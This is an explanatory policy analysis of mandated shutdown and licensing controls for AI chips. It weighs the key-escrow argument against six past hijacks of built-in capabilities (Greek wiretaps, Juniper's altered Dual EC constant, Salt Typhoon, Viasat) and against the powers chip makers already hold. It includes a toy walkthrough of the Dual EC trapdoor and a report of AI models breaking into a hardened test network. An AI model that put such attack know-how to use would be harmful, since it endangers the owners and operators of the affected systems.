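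A thief with a stolen signing key can shut down a chip that obeys signed shutdown commands. If the chip only checks for a valid permit to run, a forged permit would normally just let it run for longer. To stop that chip, an attacker would have to block genuine permits and wait for the current one to expire. A careless design could remove this protection, for example by letting a new permit with an earlier expiry date replace the current one.

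A control "fails closed" if the machine stops when contact is lost, and "fails open" if the machine keeps running. If the control fails closed, a broken server or a bankrupt licence issuer could stop chips even if nobody had stolen anything. If it fails open, a smuggler may only need to unplug the network cable to evade it.

How many chips a stolen secret puts at risk depends on where people store the secret as well as on the chip's design. Even if a hundred thousand chips each have their own shutdown key, an attacker could steal all the keys in a single break-in if one database holds them. The maker's firmware-signing key may also be able to override every individual key.

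Three familiar controls give quite different answers:

| Control | Reports or acts | Command or permit | When contact is lost | Reach of one secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote wipe on a phone | Acts, by erasing data | Command | Phone keeps working | One user's devices, or a whole company's |
| Factory-fitted car immobiliser | Acts, by blocking the engine | Checks the car key | Car needs no outside contact | Usually one car |
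| Expiring software licence | Acts, by stopping the program | Permit | Program stops at expiry | Every copy the seller licenses |

Remote wipe lets a phone's owner erase it after a theft, though a thief can avoid this by keeping the phone offline. An outsider who gets the owner's password can usually damage only that person's devices, but one who gets into an employer's administrator account may be able to wipe every phone in the company. Erased data is gone for good unless someone made a backup, so a single command can do permanent harm.

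A factory-fitted immobiliser lets the engine start only when it detects the right electronic key. A remote attacker can exploit almost nothing in it, and the usual attacker is a thief standing next to the car. Some lenders add a device that lets them block the starter remotely if the borrower misses payments. The car then accepts outside commands, and one login at the lender may be enough to block the starters of thousands of cars.

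A thief with the software licence's signing key could mostly produce free licences, which would hurt the seller and not the customers. Customers have more to fear from a failure to renew, perhaps because the seller has gone out of business. The licence looks dangerous on the fourth question alone, because one key covers every copy, but how widely a secret applies matters most when it can be used to send commands.

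The four questions leave out recovery. In the meter scenario, the attacker's change of keys mattered as much as the off command, so a fifth question is whether the owner or the maker can undo a shutdown without the attacker's cooperation.

### What criminals and foreign states would want

Criminals would mainly want a ransom. Anderson and Fuloria imagined a criminal who switches off some of a company's meters and threatens to do much worse unless the company pays. A reversible shutdown suits them well, because the victim is paying to get the machines back.

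Rental prices give a rough idea of what a victim might lose. In mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions put the price of an Nvidia H100 at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If an attacker stopped 100,000 of them, the lost rental value would be:

100,000 × $2.74 × 24 = $6,576,000 a day

At the median advertised price of $3.53, one day's lost rent would be about $8.5 million. Two weeks of lost rent at the lower price would come to $92 million. The loss could be smaller, since idle chips use less electricity, or larger if the owner had to compensate customers or repeat lost work. An owner who expected to need ten days to recover without help would lose about $66 million in rent at the lower price, and might be tempted to meet a demand for $20 million.

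A daily limit on how many chips the control could stop would reduce the loss. Using the same figures, if the limit were 1,000 chips and the operator blocked further commands after the first day, the loss would be about $66,000 for each day those chips stayed idle. Stopping them could still interrupt a training run that depended on all 100,000, but the attacker would have far less to bargain with.

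Criminals who control a data centre's servers can already stop its machines, so a mandated control would attract them most if it reached the chips of many owners at once. They could then threaten all of those owners after a single break-in.

Foreign states might want to be able to cause an outage at a time they choose. Using this ability would reveal it and give the victim a reason to repair the flaw, so a state would probably save it for a crisis, much as attackers disabled Viasat's satellite modems when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Anderson and Fuloria likewise thought a state might attack electricity meters at a time of international tension. Such an attacker would not much mind that a shutdown is noticed at once, and might prefer lasting damage to a stoppage that the victim can reverse. Stopping data centres would usually be less deadly than cutting off a country's electricity. But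 the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that people could die if the chips ran health care or critical infrastructure without a proper fallback.

States would also want intelligence. The Center warns that a flaw in a location control could expose chips used in sensitive government and military systems. A state that obtained this information would have good reason to keep quiet and go on collecting it. The escrow argument about unnoticed breaches therefore applies almost fully to controls that only report.

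AI systems are making it cheaper to find and use flaws. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models more access than intended. A chip maker's signing servers should be much harder to reach. But safeguards may not hold criminals back for long, because AISI found earlier in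 2026 that freely downloadable models trailed the best ones on cyber tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. The security company Irregular ran a test closer to the problem of chip flaws, asking models to find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any at the highest level. Even if a real break-in cost a thousand times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run, it would cost $168,000, less than the rental value of 100,000 H100s for one hour.

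## Cases in which outsiders took over a built-in capability

The attack on electricity meters that Anderson and Fuloria outlined was hypothetical, but outsiders have turned other built-in capabilities against the people who depended on them. Investigators have described six such cases in some detail, none involving an AI chip. The cases date from 2004 to 2024. In three, the capability gave access to communications, and in the other three it could track or disable a machine.

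### Wiretaps on the Greek government

In August 2004 intruders altered the software in Vodafone Greece's telephone switches and began listening to about 100 mobile phones. Their targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, several peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the case from parliamentary testimony and technical records.

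Ericsson, the Swedish company that made the switches, had designed them to allow police wiretaps. One part of the software copied a call and sent the copy to a police line. A separate management program, which Ericsson sold as an option, let the phone company enter each court order and kept a record of it. An auditor could compare this record with the taps running in the switch and treat any tap without a matching order as a sign of abuse.

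Vodafone had not bought the management program, but it received the copying function in a software upgrade in early 2003. Its switches could therefore tap calls, but the company had no list of authorised taps to check active taps against.

The intruders had 14 mobile phones ready to receive the copied calls. Their program, equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code, hid itself from the technicians' routine checks. On 24 January 2005 they updated it and accidentally stopped some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson reported the rogue software on 4 March, and Vodafone removed it four days later. The taps had run for almost seven months, not the ten that some accounts give.

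Nobody has established who the intruders were or how they got in. They needed expert knowledge of Ericsson's unusual programming language, but many engineers in Athens had it because a local contractor wrote much of the switch software. The intruders may have had help inside Vodafone or worked remotely. Vodafone destroyed its visitor books and wiped access logs during an upgrade, so the evidence that could have settled these questions is gone. The company also probably warned the intruders by removing their software so quickly. A Greek regulator fined it €76 million.

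According to a summary of reactions on Spinellis's blog, Blaze saw the affair as evidence that wiretapping interfaces attract abuse. Steven Bellovin, another signatory of the exceptional-access papers, agreed but also stressed the need for good logs. The case supports both points, because the intruders used a path that existed only for police, and the missing management program made them harder to catch.

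Vodafone had received the function, which was built for police use, without ordering it. Greek law had not forced the company to install it either. The decree that set out procedures for lawful interception took effect on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone removed the rogue software.

### A changed constant in Juniper's firewalls

Companies and government agencies used NetScreen firewalls, made by the US company Juniper Networks, to send encrypted traffic between their offices. In December 2015 Juniper announced that an internal review had found unauthorised code that could let an attacker decrypt this traffic. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, by Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, explains what had happened, based on a comparison of dozens of versions of the firewall's software.

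Encryption keys must be unpredictable, so a firewall makes them with a random-number generator. Juniper had chosen Dual EC, a generator designed by the NSA that was then a US government standard. It relies on two public constants, P and Q. Anyone who knows the hidden relation between them can use a small sample of the generator's output to predict its later output, including future keys.

A toy version with small numbers shows how this works. Each result is the remainder after division by 101. Suppose Q is 7, P is 35 and the generator's secret internal number is 12:

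- The generator publishes 12 × 7 = 84.
- It then replaces its secret number with 12 × 35 = 420, which leaves 16.
- An eavesdropper who knows that P is 5 times Q computes 84 × 5 = 420, which also leaves 16.

The eavesdropper now has the generator's new secret number and can predict all of its later output. In the real system the constants are points on an elliptic curve, and there is no publicly known way to work out the multiplier from them. But someone who chose the constants could have chosen the multiplier first.

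Suppose an intruder changes Q from 7 to 79. The generator computes 12 × 79 = 948, which leaves 39, and publishes 39. The old multiplier now gives 39 × 5 = 195, which leaves 94, the wrong answer. The intruder picked 79 because 3 × 79 leaves 35, which makes 3 the new multiplier. It gives 39 × 3 = 117, which leaves 16, the right answer. By changing one constant, the intruder has become able to eavesdrop, and anyone who could do so before no longer can.

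Juniper introduced Dual EC in October 2008 with its own value of Q and has never explained where that value came from. Nobody outside the company can say whether anyone knew the original multiplier. By August 2012, someone who could edit Juniper's source code had replaced Q, and Juniper distributed the altered version in its official releases for more than three years.

In 2013, after press reports strongly implied that the NSA had deliberately weakened Dual EC, Juniper said that a second generator safeguarded its devices by processing Dual EC's output before anything used it. Checkoway and colleagues found that the second generator never ran in the default configuration because of a programming error, which the laboratory that certified the product had missed. To confirm the danger, the researchers put their own constant into a Juniper device and decrypted three kinds of test connections.

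Researchers could not show that the intruder had decrypted anything, and nobody has publicly identified the culprit. Customers could not have noticed the change, because the output of the altered generator, Dual EC, still looked random. Juniper's first repair restored the old constant. The company agreed to remove Dual EC only after press coverage of the research.

Someone also added a hidden administrator password to the same software, apparently as a separate operation. That was an ordinary back door that needed no existing capability. A back door in the constant was much easier to hide, because adding eavesdropping to a product without such a generator would normally require large changes that a reviewer might notice.

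No law required Juniper to use Dual EC, and the company may not have meant to give anyone access. Checkoway and colleagues still treat it as, in effect, an exceptional-access system, with the multiplier as the escrow key. Matthew Green worked on both this research and "Keys Under Doormats", so this interpretation comes partly from the group that wrote that paper, but the technical findings do not depend on the interpretation.

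The escrow argument mostly concerns the theft of secret keys. The Juniper case adds a second risk, because the intruder changed the system to work with a new key and did not need to steal the existing one. Someone with access to a chip maker's development system might do the same by replacing the public key that a chip uses to recognise a valid permit. If this happened before the maker signed the firmware, secure boot would accept the altered version as genuine.

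### Salt Typhoon and the US wiretap systems

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires US phone companies to build their networks so that investigators with a court order can intercept communications. This is the clearest example of a legal mandate among the six cases.

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government. Investigators were examining its intrusions by early summer 2024, and the Wall Street Journal revealed them in October. A month later the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said the intruders had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. The agencies said the intruders had also copied information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests.

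The statement does not say that the intruders set up their own wiretaps. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) quotes an FBI notice from the following April that describes much the same losses. On this evidence, the intruders read information in the wiretap systems, but it is unclear whether they ever operated those systems.

The intruders did not always enter through the wiretap systems. A senior FBI official said in December 2024 that the campaign had "much broader" aims, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). At two of the companies, investigators found that the intruders had explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap system. Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks* attributes the break-ins to flaws in Fortinet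 and Cisco equipment that carriers use for ordinary network traffic.

Estimates of the Salt Typhoon campaign's size measure different things. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, counts at least nine major US telecom and broadband providers. In 2024 Nextgov put the total at around 80 providers in the United States and abroad. The FBI later counted roughly 200 US organisations and traced the activity back to at least 2019, according to Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers*. The larger totals cover the whole campaign and do not show how many wiretap systems the intruders entered or how long they stayed in them.

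Intruders inside a carrier can steal call records even if it has no wiretap system. If it has one, they can also steal the names of people under surveillance, which a foreign intelligence service could use to learn which of its agents the FBI had discovered. In 2015, Abelson and colleagues described an earlier case in which Chinese agents broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably for the same purpose.

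In August 2026, a House committee found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and connections in the United States after regulators had barred them from the market. One carrier's network appeared in routing data for servers that the campaign used, but the committee did not accuse the carriers' employees of taking part, according to SC Media's *Chinese telecom companies retain US network ties despite security concerns*.

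A report written for CISA in June 2022 warned officials about the carriers' general security, citing "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telephone networks. The agency kept the report from the public for four years. One weakness it described was in an old protocol that phone networks use to exchange signals. A former official told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon used this protocol for some early reconnaissance, but two former officials said the group did not get in that way.

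After the intrusions, the Federal Communications Commission interpreted the wiretap law as also requiring carriers to secure their networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026) reports that a new chairman withdrew this rule in late 2025 and relied on voluntary commitments instead. Carriers still had a legal duty to provide wiretap access, but no longer had the broader duty to protect the networks that contain it. The article also reports Senator Maria Cantwell's complaint that AT&T and Verizon had refused to give her their security reviews and had stopped the company that conducted them from sharing them.

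The government's own surveillance records have also been a target. In February 2026 the FBI noticed suspicious activity on a system that held phone numbers dialled by people under surveillance and personal details of people it was investigating, according to the Associated Press's *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activity on system holding sensitive surveillance information* (2026). *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026) quotes a source as saying that the incident involved a system for managing wiretaps and foreign-intelligence warrants. The intruders came in through an outside vendor, and the FBI later classified the breach as a "major incident", according to *FBI Warns Congress* (Thomas, 2026). Several news outlets reported that officials suspected China, but the outlets did not establish a link to Salt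 Typhoon.

### A borrowed password at a car dealership

Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, fitted cars with a device that could block the starter or sound the horn. Staff used it through a website when a buyer fell behind on payments. In February 2010 the dealership laid off a 20-year-old employee, and its customers' cars soon began to malfunction.

*Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that police said the former employee had logged in with a colleague's password. The dealership had closed his own account. According to a Wired report quoted in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier), he first searched for particular customers by name. He then found a list of all 1,100 customers whose cars had the device and allegedly worked through it in alphabetical order.

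Police counted more than 100 affected cars, including those whose horns went off, but news reports often gave the figure as 100 disabled cars. The Christian Science Monitor's *Disgruntled hacker remotely disables 100 cars* reports that dozens of cars would not start and that alarms sounded on dozens more. Some owners missed work and had to pay for tow trucks.

The dealership initially blamed mechanical faults, although staff had noticed strange changes in its records, including a car listed as sold to the dead rapper Tupac Shakur. The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010) reports that the trouble stopped when the dealership reset its passwords. Police traced the logins to the former employee's computer and arrested him on 17 March, about a month after the first signs of trouble. They charged him with breaching computer security, so this account rests on accusations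 rather than a court's findings.

The attack needed almost no technical skill. Anyone with an ordinary employee's login could send commands to every car on the list without a second person's approval. Limiting commands to five cars a day would hardly have affected the dealership's normal business, but it would have greatly slowed the attack.

### Satellite modems that erased their own settings

Viasat, a US satellite company, provided home internet service in Europe through the KA-SAT satellite. The network's operator could send management commands to customers' modems. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders used those commands to overwrite data that the modems needed to connect.

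Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) says that the intruders got in through a misconfigured remote-access appliance. They reached the part of the network that staff used to manage the modems, and from there they sent commands to a large number of modems at once. Starting shortly after 4 a.m. Greenwich time, large numbers of modems across Europe disconnected over about 45 minutes. The company lost contact with tens of thousands in total. Its staff could see the attack as it happened but could not stop it in time.

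Restoring service took much longer than disabling it, even though the attackers had not physically damaged the equipment. According to Viasat, a factory reset would fully restore an affected modem. Some customers received a repair over the air, but for many others a replacement was faster. Five weeks after the attack, the company had shipped nearly 30,000 modems to its distributors.

Viasat described destructive commands and found no sign of tampering with the modems' software. Digital Watch's *Viasat shares details on KA-SAT satellite service cyberattack* reports that the security firm SentinelOne instead concluded that the attackers had used a data-erasing program. Viasat later accepted that such a program was consistent with the attack, according to BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency*. The disagreement matters little here because both explanations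 are compatible with intruders using the management network to reach the modems.

Britain, the European Union and the United States blamed Russia. The attack also cut remote control of about a fifth of the wind turbines that the German company Enercon operated, perhaps unintentionally, according to a paper quoted in the magazine Aerospace America. But it affected only the consumer section of the network. Government customers, aircraft and ships using the same satellite kept their service.

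No government had ordered the company to include these commands. Any large modem network needs a way to configure its equipment remotely, so staff would have had this power even if nobody had wanted an off switch.

### Anti-theft software for laptops

LoJack for Laptops, from the Canadian company Absolute Software, helps owners locate or lock stolen computers. A small component in the laptop's start-up firmware can reinstall the program if a thief wipes or replaces the disk. This persistence would also be useful to a spy.

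In May 2018 the security company Arbor Networks described altered copies of the program that contacted an attacker's server instead of Absolute's. In September the Slovak security company ESET published a fuller investigation, *LoJax* (2018). It attributed the operation to Sednit, also known as Fancy Bear, a group US prosecutors have linked to Russian military intelligence. The group had used altered copies since at least early 2017, and its targets included government organisations in the Balkans and central and eastern Europe.

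The attackers could redirect the program because its design did not adequately protect the server address stored inside it. They also wrote their own program into the firmware of at least one computer, copying the method LoJack uses to survive a disk replacement. ESET noted that this firmware module lacked a valid signature and that secure boot would have blocked it if properly enabled.

The attackers reused a legitimate program and copied a technique, but they did not take over the anti-theft service itself. They needed extensive control of a computer before they could change its firmware, and ESET did not report that they had broken into Absolute's servers or sent commands to its customers. The case shows that a design meant to keep software in place when a thief tries to remove it can also help an intruder stay on a computer despite the owner's efforts.

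### Ways in and legal origins

The six cases involved several kinds of weakness and offer uneven support for the premises of the key-escrow argument:

| Case | How outsiders gained control | Origin of the capability | Premises supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone Greece | Altered code, possibly with an insider's help | Police function, but not yet a Greek legal requirement | 1, 6 |
| Juniper | Altered source code, made effective by design flaws | Voluntary use of a government standard | 4, 6 |
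| Salt Typhoon | Intrusion through other network equipment | Required by US law | 3 |
| Austin | Former insider with a colleague's password | Commercial | 2, 3 |
| Viasat | Wrongly configured remote access | Commercial | 3, part of 6 |
| LoJax | Altered copies of a poorly protected program | Commercial | 4, part of 6 |

Premise 3, that a few valuable secrets attract attackers, has fairly good support if "secrets" includes logins and management systems. One login in Austin gave access to 1,100 cars, and one management network gave access to tens of thousands of modems. The main danger in the original argument was the theft of a master signing key or escrow key. No public account of the six cases describes such a theft, and the attackers got in by easier means.

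Premise 6, that breaches are hard to detect or undo, depends on the kind of capability, such as reading secrets or disabling machines. The Greek and Juniper intruders went unnoticed for months or years. Viasat's staff saw the modems go offline within minutes, but repairs took weeks. In Austin the victims noticed immediately, and new passwords ended the attack.

The cases in this section do not directly support premise 5, that other governments will demand the same control. The attackers in the Salt Typhoon, Viasat and LoJax cases apparently worked for foreign states, but they broke in, and no public account describes those states demanding access from the companies.

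Of these cases, only the US wiretap systems existed because the law where the attack took place required them. Commercial capabilities failed in similar ways, which suggests that the danger depends mainly on what a capability can do and how well its operators protect it. A mandate still matters because it prevents the owner from giving up the capability. A US phone company cannot legally remove its wiretap access, whereas the Austin dealership could have stopped using its starter-blocking device.

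### How much six failures can show

These cases became well known because something went wrong, and nobody has counted the remote management systems, wiretap functions and anti-theft programs that outsiders have never taken over. The failure rate is therefore unknown. Six failures would be a rate of 1% among 600 comparable systems, but 0.001% among 600,000. The rate would also depend on which systems count as comparable, because a car dealership's website has little in common with a national telephone network.

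The known cases are a minimum, because others may have gone undiscovered or undisclosed. The Greek operation was discovered because its own software interfered with text messages, and the altered Juniper constant remained in official releases for more than three years. Reid and colleagues note that the FBI rarely discloses breaches of its systems.

Only some of the six cases are hijacks in the strict sense. The clearest are Vodafone Greece, Austin and Viasat, where outsiders used an existing capability against the people who relied on it. Juniper's intruder prepared to do the same, but there is no public proof that anyone used the altered constant. Salt Typhoon copied data from wiretap systems, and the group behind LoJax borrowed a design.

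The attackers depended on the built-in capability to different degrees. Without it, the former employee in Austin could have altered the dealership's records but could not have stopped a car. The Greek intruders had enough control over the switches to write their own wiretapping function, although this would have been harder and might have been easier to spot. Salt Typhoon was already inside the carriers' networks, so the wiretap systems mainly gave it the list of surveillance targets. In the Viasat attack, the capability let the attackers disable modems across Europe in under an hour, but the company could hardly have run its service without something like it.

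The same question applies to AI chips, whose makers already control the firmware. A mandated control would add the most danger if it gave another organisation the power to stop the chips, or if it let an attacker succeed with one login instead of a much harder break-in.

In 2015 Abelson and colleagues wrote that state actors and others had exploited weaknesses related to telephone wiretap requirements in "a small but troubling number of cases". The later record fits that description. Outsiders with very different levels of skill have repeatedly taken over capabilities meant for someone else, in different industries. Hijacking is therefore a real possibility for a chip control, but these cases cannot be used to estimate how likely it is for any particular design.

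## What chip makers can already do to chips they have sold

Premise 1 of the key-escrow argument is that a built-in control gives attackers a way in that they would not otherwise have. AI chips seem to be an exception, because Nvidia could already sign firmware that shuts a GPU down, and anyone who stole its signing key could do the same. A law requiring an off switch may therefore add little risk.

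The marginal risk of a control is the danger it adds to that created by the chip maker's existing powers. If chip owners can expect to lose $10 million a year to hijacks without the control and $14 million with it, the marginal risk is $4 million a year. Estimating it requires knowing roughly what makers can do today and how well they and their customers have kept outsiders from using those powers.

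### Firmware, drivers and certificates

A maker that signs harmful firmware still has to get it onto the chips, usually through a driver update, and the data centre's staff normally decide when to install it. Careful operators try an update on a few machines first, so firmware that disables machines would probably not reach the rest, unless its author had set it to take effect at a later date.

Makers can also withhold software. In October 2024, Russian users complained that they could no longer download drivers for Nvidia's GeForce graphics cards. Volokita (2024), in *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates*, reports similar problems in Belarus and says downloads still worked through a VPN, a service that can hide a user's location. Alcorn (2023), in *Russia*, cites Russian media reports that Intel had resumed driver downloads in Russia after blocking them in response to US sanctions.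 A chip without new drivers can keep running on the old ones, but it misses later security fixes.

A company that signs certificates can also revoke them, declaring that they should no longer be trusted. If Nvidia revoked the certificate for one GPU's device key, the GPU would still work, but it would fail attestation, and cloud customers who insist on attestation would refuse to use it. At present this would mainly hurt companies that rent out GPUs for confidential work. If a law required GPUs to pass attestation in order to run, revoking a GPU's certificate would disable it. A mandate can therefore add risk by making an existing power more dangerous, even if it adds no new code to the chip.

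### Software that slows down without a licence

Nvidia already sells a product that works much like the proposed licensing controls. Its virtual-GPU software lets several virtual machines, which are simulated computers on one server, share a physical GPU. Each virtual machine needs a licence. According to Nvidia's *Licensing*, which covers the version for AI and other computing, an unlicensed machine runs at full capability for 20 minutes, after which its computing performance drops "to an idle level". A licensed machine that loses contact with the licence server slows down after seven days by default. In either case, full performance returns once the machine has a valid licence.

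Without a license, the graphics versions lose performance in stages, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*. After 20 minutes, the software limits the display to 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs. After 24 hours, it lowers the limit to 3 frames per second and disables CUDA. Nvidia's *Luxmark causes a segmentation fault on an unlicensed Linux client* (2026), a note on a newer release, confirms that the software still disables CUDA on unlicensed machines. For some other uses, such as running ordinary PC applications on an undivided GPU, the software does not enforce the license, and Nvidia relies on its contract with the customer.

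This software only checks for a permit, so an attacker trying to stop a licensed machine by cutting it off from the licence server would have to keep it cut off for a week. Customers can make this harder. According to Nvidia's guide to the licence system, they can run their own licence server with no connection to the company, or keep a licence in a file on the machine itself. Up to nine copies of such a server can back each other up. The files that supply it with licences last three years, so a break-in at Nvidia would not immediately affect a customer who had recently downloaded one.

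Nvidia has used this power against existing customers. It stopped selling and renewing the licences in Russia in 2022, and Leave Russia, a site that tracks foreign companies' withdrawal from the country, dates the decision to 1 July. Andreikovets, in *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies*, cites the newspaper Kommersant, which reported that a server with two Nvidia cards could serve eight players at once with the licences but only two without them. Nvidia did not have to send anything to the cards. The case shows that a maker can reduce what customers get from hardware they already own by declining to renew a licence, though it was not a hijack, because Nvidia is the intended authority for its own licences.

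### The theft of Nvidia's certificates

In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and claimed to have taken a terabyte of data. According to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022), Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had taken employees' passwords and some proprietary information, but did not confirm how much. The group then published about 20 gigabytes of data. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that this included two code-signing certificates that Nvidia had used to mark Windows drivers and programs as its own.

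By early March, security researchers had found malware signed with certificates stolen from Nvidia. According to Threatpost, it included tools for stealing stored passwords and controlling a victim's computer remotely. TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* calls the two certificates valid, but Threatpost and ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* say that both had expired. Windows still loaded drivers signed with them.

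Abelson and colleagues feared this kind of theft, which none of the six earlier cases included. But it did not give the thieves control of Nvidia's chips. Windows accepted software signed with the stolen certificates, but a GPU separately checks the firmware that a driver delivers. None of these reports mentions the theft of a firmware-signing key. The theft put Windows users in general at risk, including those who had never bought an Nvidia product.

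The theft does show that a stolen signing key can remain useful after its owner has retired it. The same could happen with a chip that checks permits offline, because it would keep accepting permits signed with the stolen key until somebody updated it.

### The second computer in the server

Chip makers do not normally run a server's management controller, but it still matters for marginal risk because an outsider who takes it over can cut the GPU's power.

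In June 2025, CISA (2025) added a flaw in MegaRAC, management-controller software from the US company AMI, to its catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have used. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes it as the first management-controller flaw in the catalogue. Eclypsium discovered the flaw and sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in stressing the danger. An attacker who could reach the controller over a network could take full control of it without a password. The attacker could then alter the server's firmware, restart the machine endlessly or permanently damage it by raising the voltage. Eclypsium lists AMD, Arm, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro as manufacturers whose servers use AMI's software.

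The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports that a search in May 2026 found 36,872 management interfaces open to the public internet. Before any login, about two-thirds gave out data that an attacker could use to work out a password. Over 30% of the passwords behind that data were common words or followed predictable factory patterns. Some of the servers belonged to GPU rental companies that had never changed the factory password.

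In August HD Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, presented 123 flaws in management controllers from eight vendors. According to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, the flaws raised the share of internet-facing controllers that an outsider could easily enter from about 8% to 21%, and the share on companies' internal networks from about 12% to roughly a third. Several were in OpenBMC, shared software that Nvidia, Intel, Google and others use in some products. todb's *Lights Out* (2026), which runZero published in September, gives details of these. In April Cisco had fixed a flaw that let a remote attacker take over a server's management controller without a password. Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026) reported that nobody was known to be exploiting it at the time.

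A mandated off switch might add little risk for a poorly protected data centre, because a criminal could already stop its machines by easier means. A well-run operator keeps its management controllers on a separate network that outsiders cannot reach. The switch would add more risk for that operator, because it could open a path that the operator's own precautions do not cover.

### Signing keys that nobody is known to have stolen

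Apple's record supports Ray Ozzie's point that phone makers can protect very valuable keys. The company has sold the iPhone since 2007, and no theft of the keys that authorise its system software has become public.

However, one key's clean record is only limited evidence that the risk of theft is low. If a key has the same chance *p* of being stolen each year, the chance that it survives *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an annual risk of 14%, the chance of 19 clean years would be 0.86¹⁹, or about 6%. A record like Apple's therefore makes an annual risk much above 14% unlikely, but it does little to show whether the risk is 5% or 0.05%. Ten independent keys with equally long clean records would be much better evidence, because even an annual risk of 1.5% per key would have only about a 6% chance of producing no thefts in 190 key-years.

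These calculations assume that every theft becomes public, but a foreign intelligence service would try to keep its thefts secret. If only half of all thefts became public, the ten clean records would be consistent with an annual risk of about 3%.

A list of signing keys chosen because nobody has stolen them is bound to have a perfect record. A fair list would also include the stolen keys behind Nvidia's Windows certificates, and Venafi, a security company, likens that breach to earlier ones at Adobe and Opera. The unstolen keys show that a company can protect a signing key for a long time, but not that a new licence issuer would manage it.

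### What a mandate would add

Defenders of the key-escrow argument can reply that a mandate adds risk in five ways, even when the maker can already disable its chips. First, it would turn an unused power into a routine one. To disable its customers' chips today, Nvidia would have to write and test the firmware, find staff willing to sign it and get customers to install it. With a mandated off switch, most of that work would already be done, and an intruder would only need to give the order.

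Routine use also exposes keys. If a million chips each needed a new permit every month, the issuer would have to sign about 33,000 permits a day, which it could hardly do with a key locked in a vault. But frequent signing does not always lead to theft. Apple's servers authorise each installation of system software on an iPhone, and their keys are not known to have been stolen. This first claim is therefore sound for off switches and weaker for permits. It hardly applies to a location check that can only report, since nobody would be practising how to disable chips.

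The second claim is that a mandate adds government staff and servers to those who can use the power. Whether this makes a hijack more likely depends on how the authority is divided. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing the maker's firmware key, and the same independent chance of stealing a new key held by a government agency. If either key can stop the chips, the chance that thieves get at least one is:

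1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

The mandate has nearly doubled the risk. Suppose instead that the new off switch needs two signatures, one with the agency's key and one with a separate key held by the maker, which thieves also have a 1% chance of stealing. If nobody can break into both organisations the same way, thieves have only a 0.01% chance of getting both keys, and the mandate raises the total risk from 1% to about 1.01%. The total cannot fall below 1%, because the maker's firmware key still works alone. To make owners safer than they are now, a law would also have to limit the maker's existing power, for instance by requiring a second signature on firmware.

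A mandate would also cover every maker at once, so a single flaw might affect all of them. The MegaRAC and OpenBMC flaws show that this can happen without a law, because companies share suppliers and code. A mandate would increase that risk if it required the whole industry to use one program or one licence issuer. If the law only set a goal and let each maker design its own control, a flaw in Nvidia's design need not affect AMD's chips. A government database that collected reports from every maker would still be a shared target.

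The claim that a mandate prevents owners from opting out is the hardest to dispute, because a control that owners could refuse would not stop smugglers. Owners already cannot replace Nvidia's firmware with their own, but they can postpone an update, do without virtual GPUs, run their own licence server or disconnect a management controller from the internet. These are ordinary security precautions, and a mandate could forbid similar ones for the new control. The added risk would be greatest for owners who would have taken them.

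The last claim is that a mandate would slow the removal of a flawed feature. Such features can survive for years without legal protection. The password weakness in the exposed management interfaces has been public since 2013, and Dell says no patch exists because the fault is in the standard. Windows kept accepting Nvidia's expired certificates, although no law required it to.

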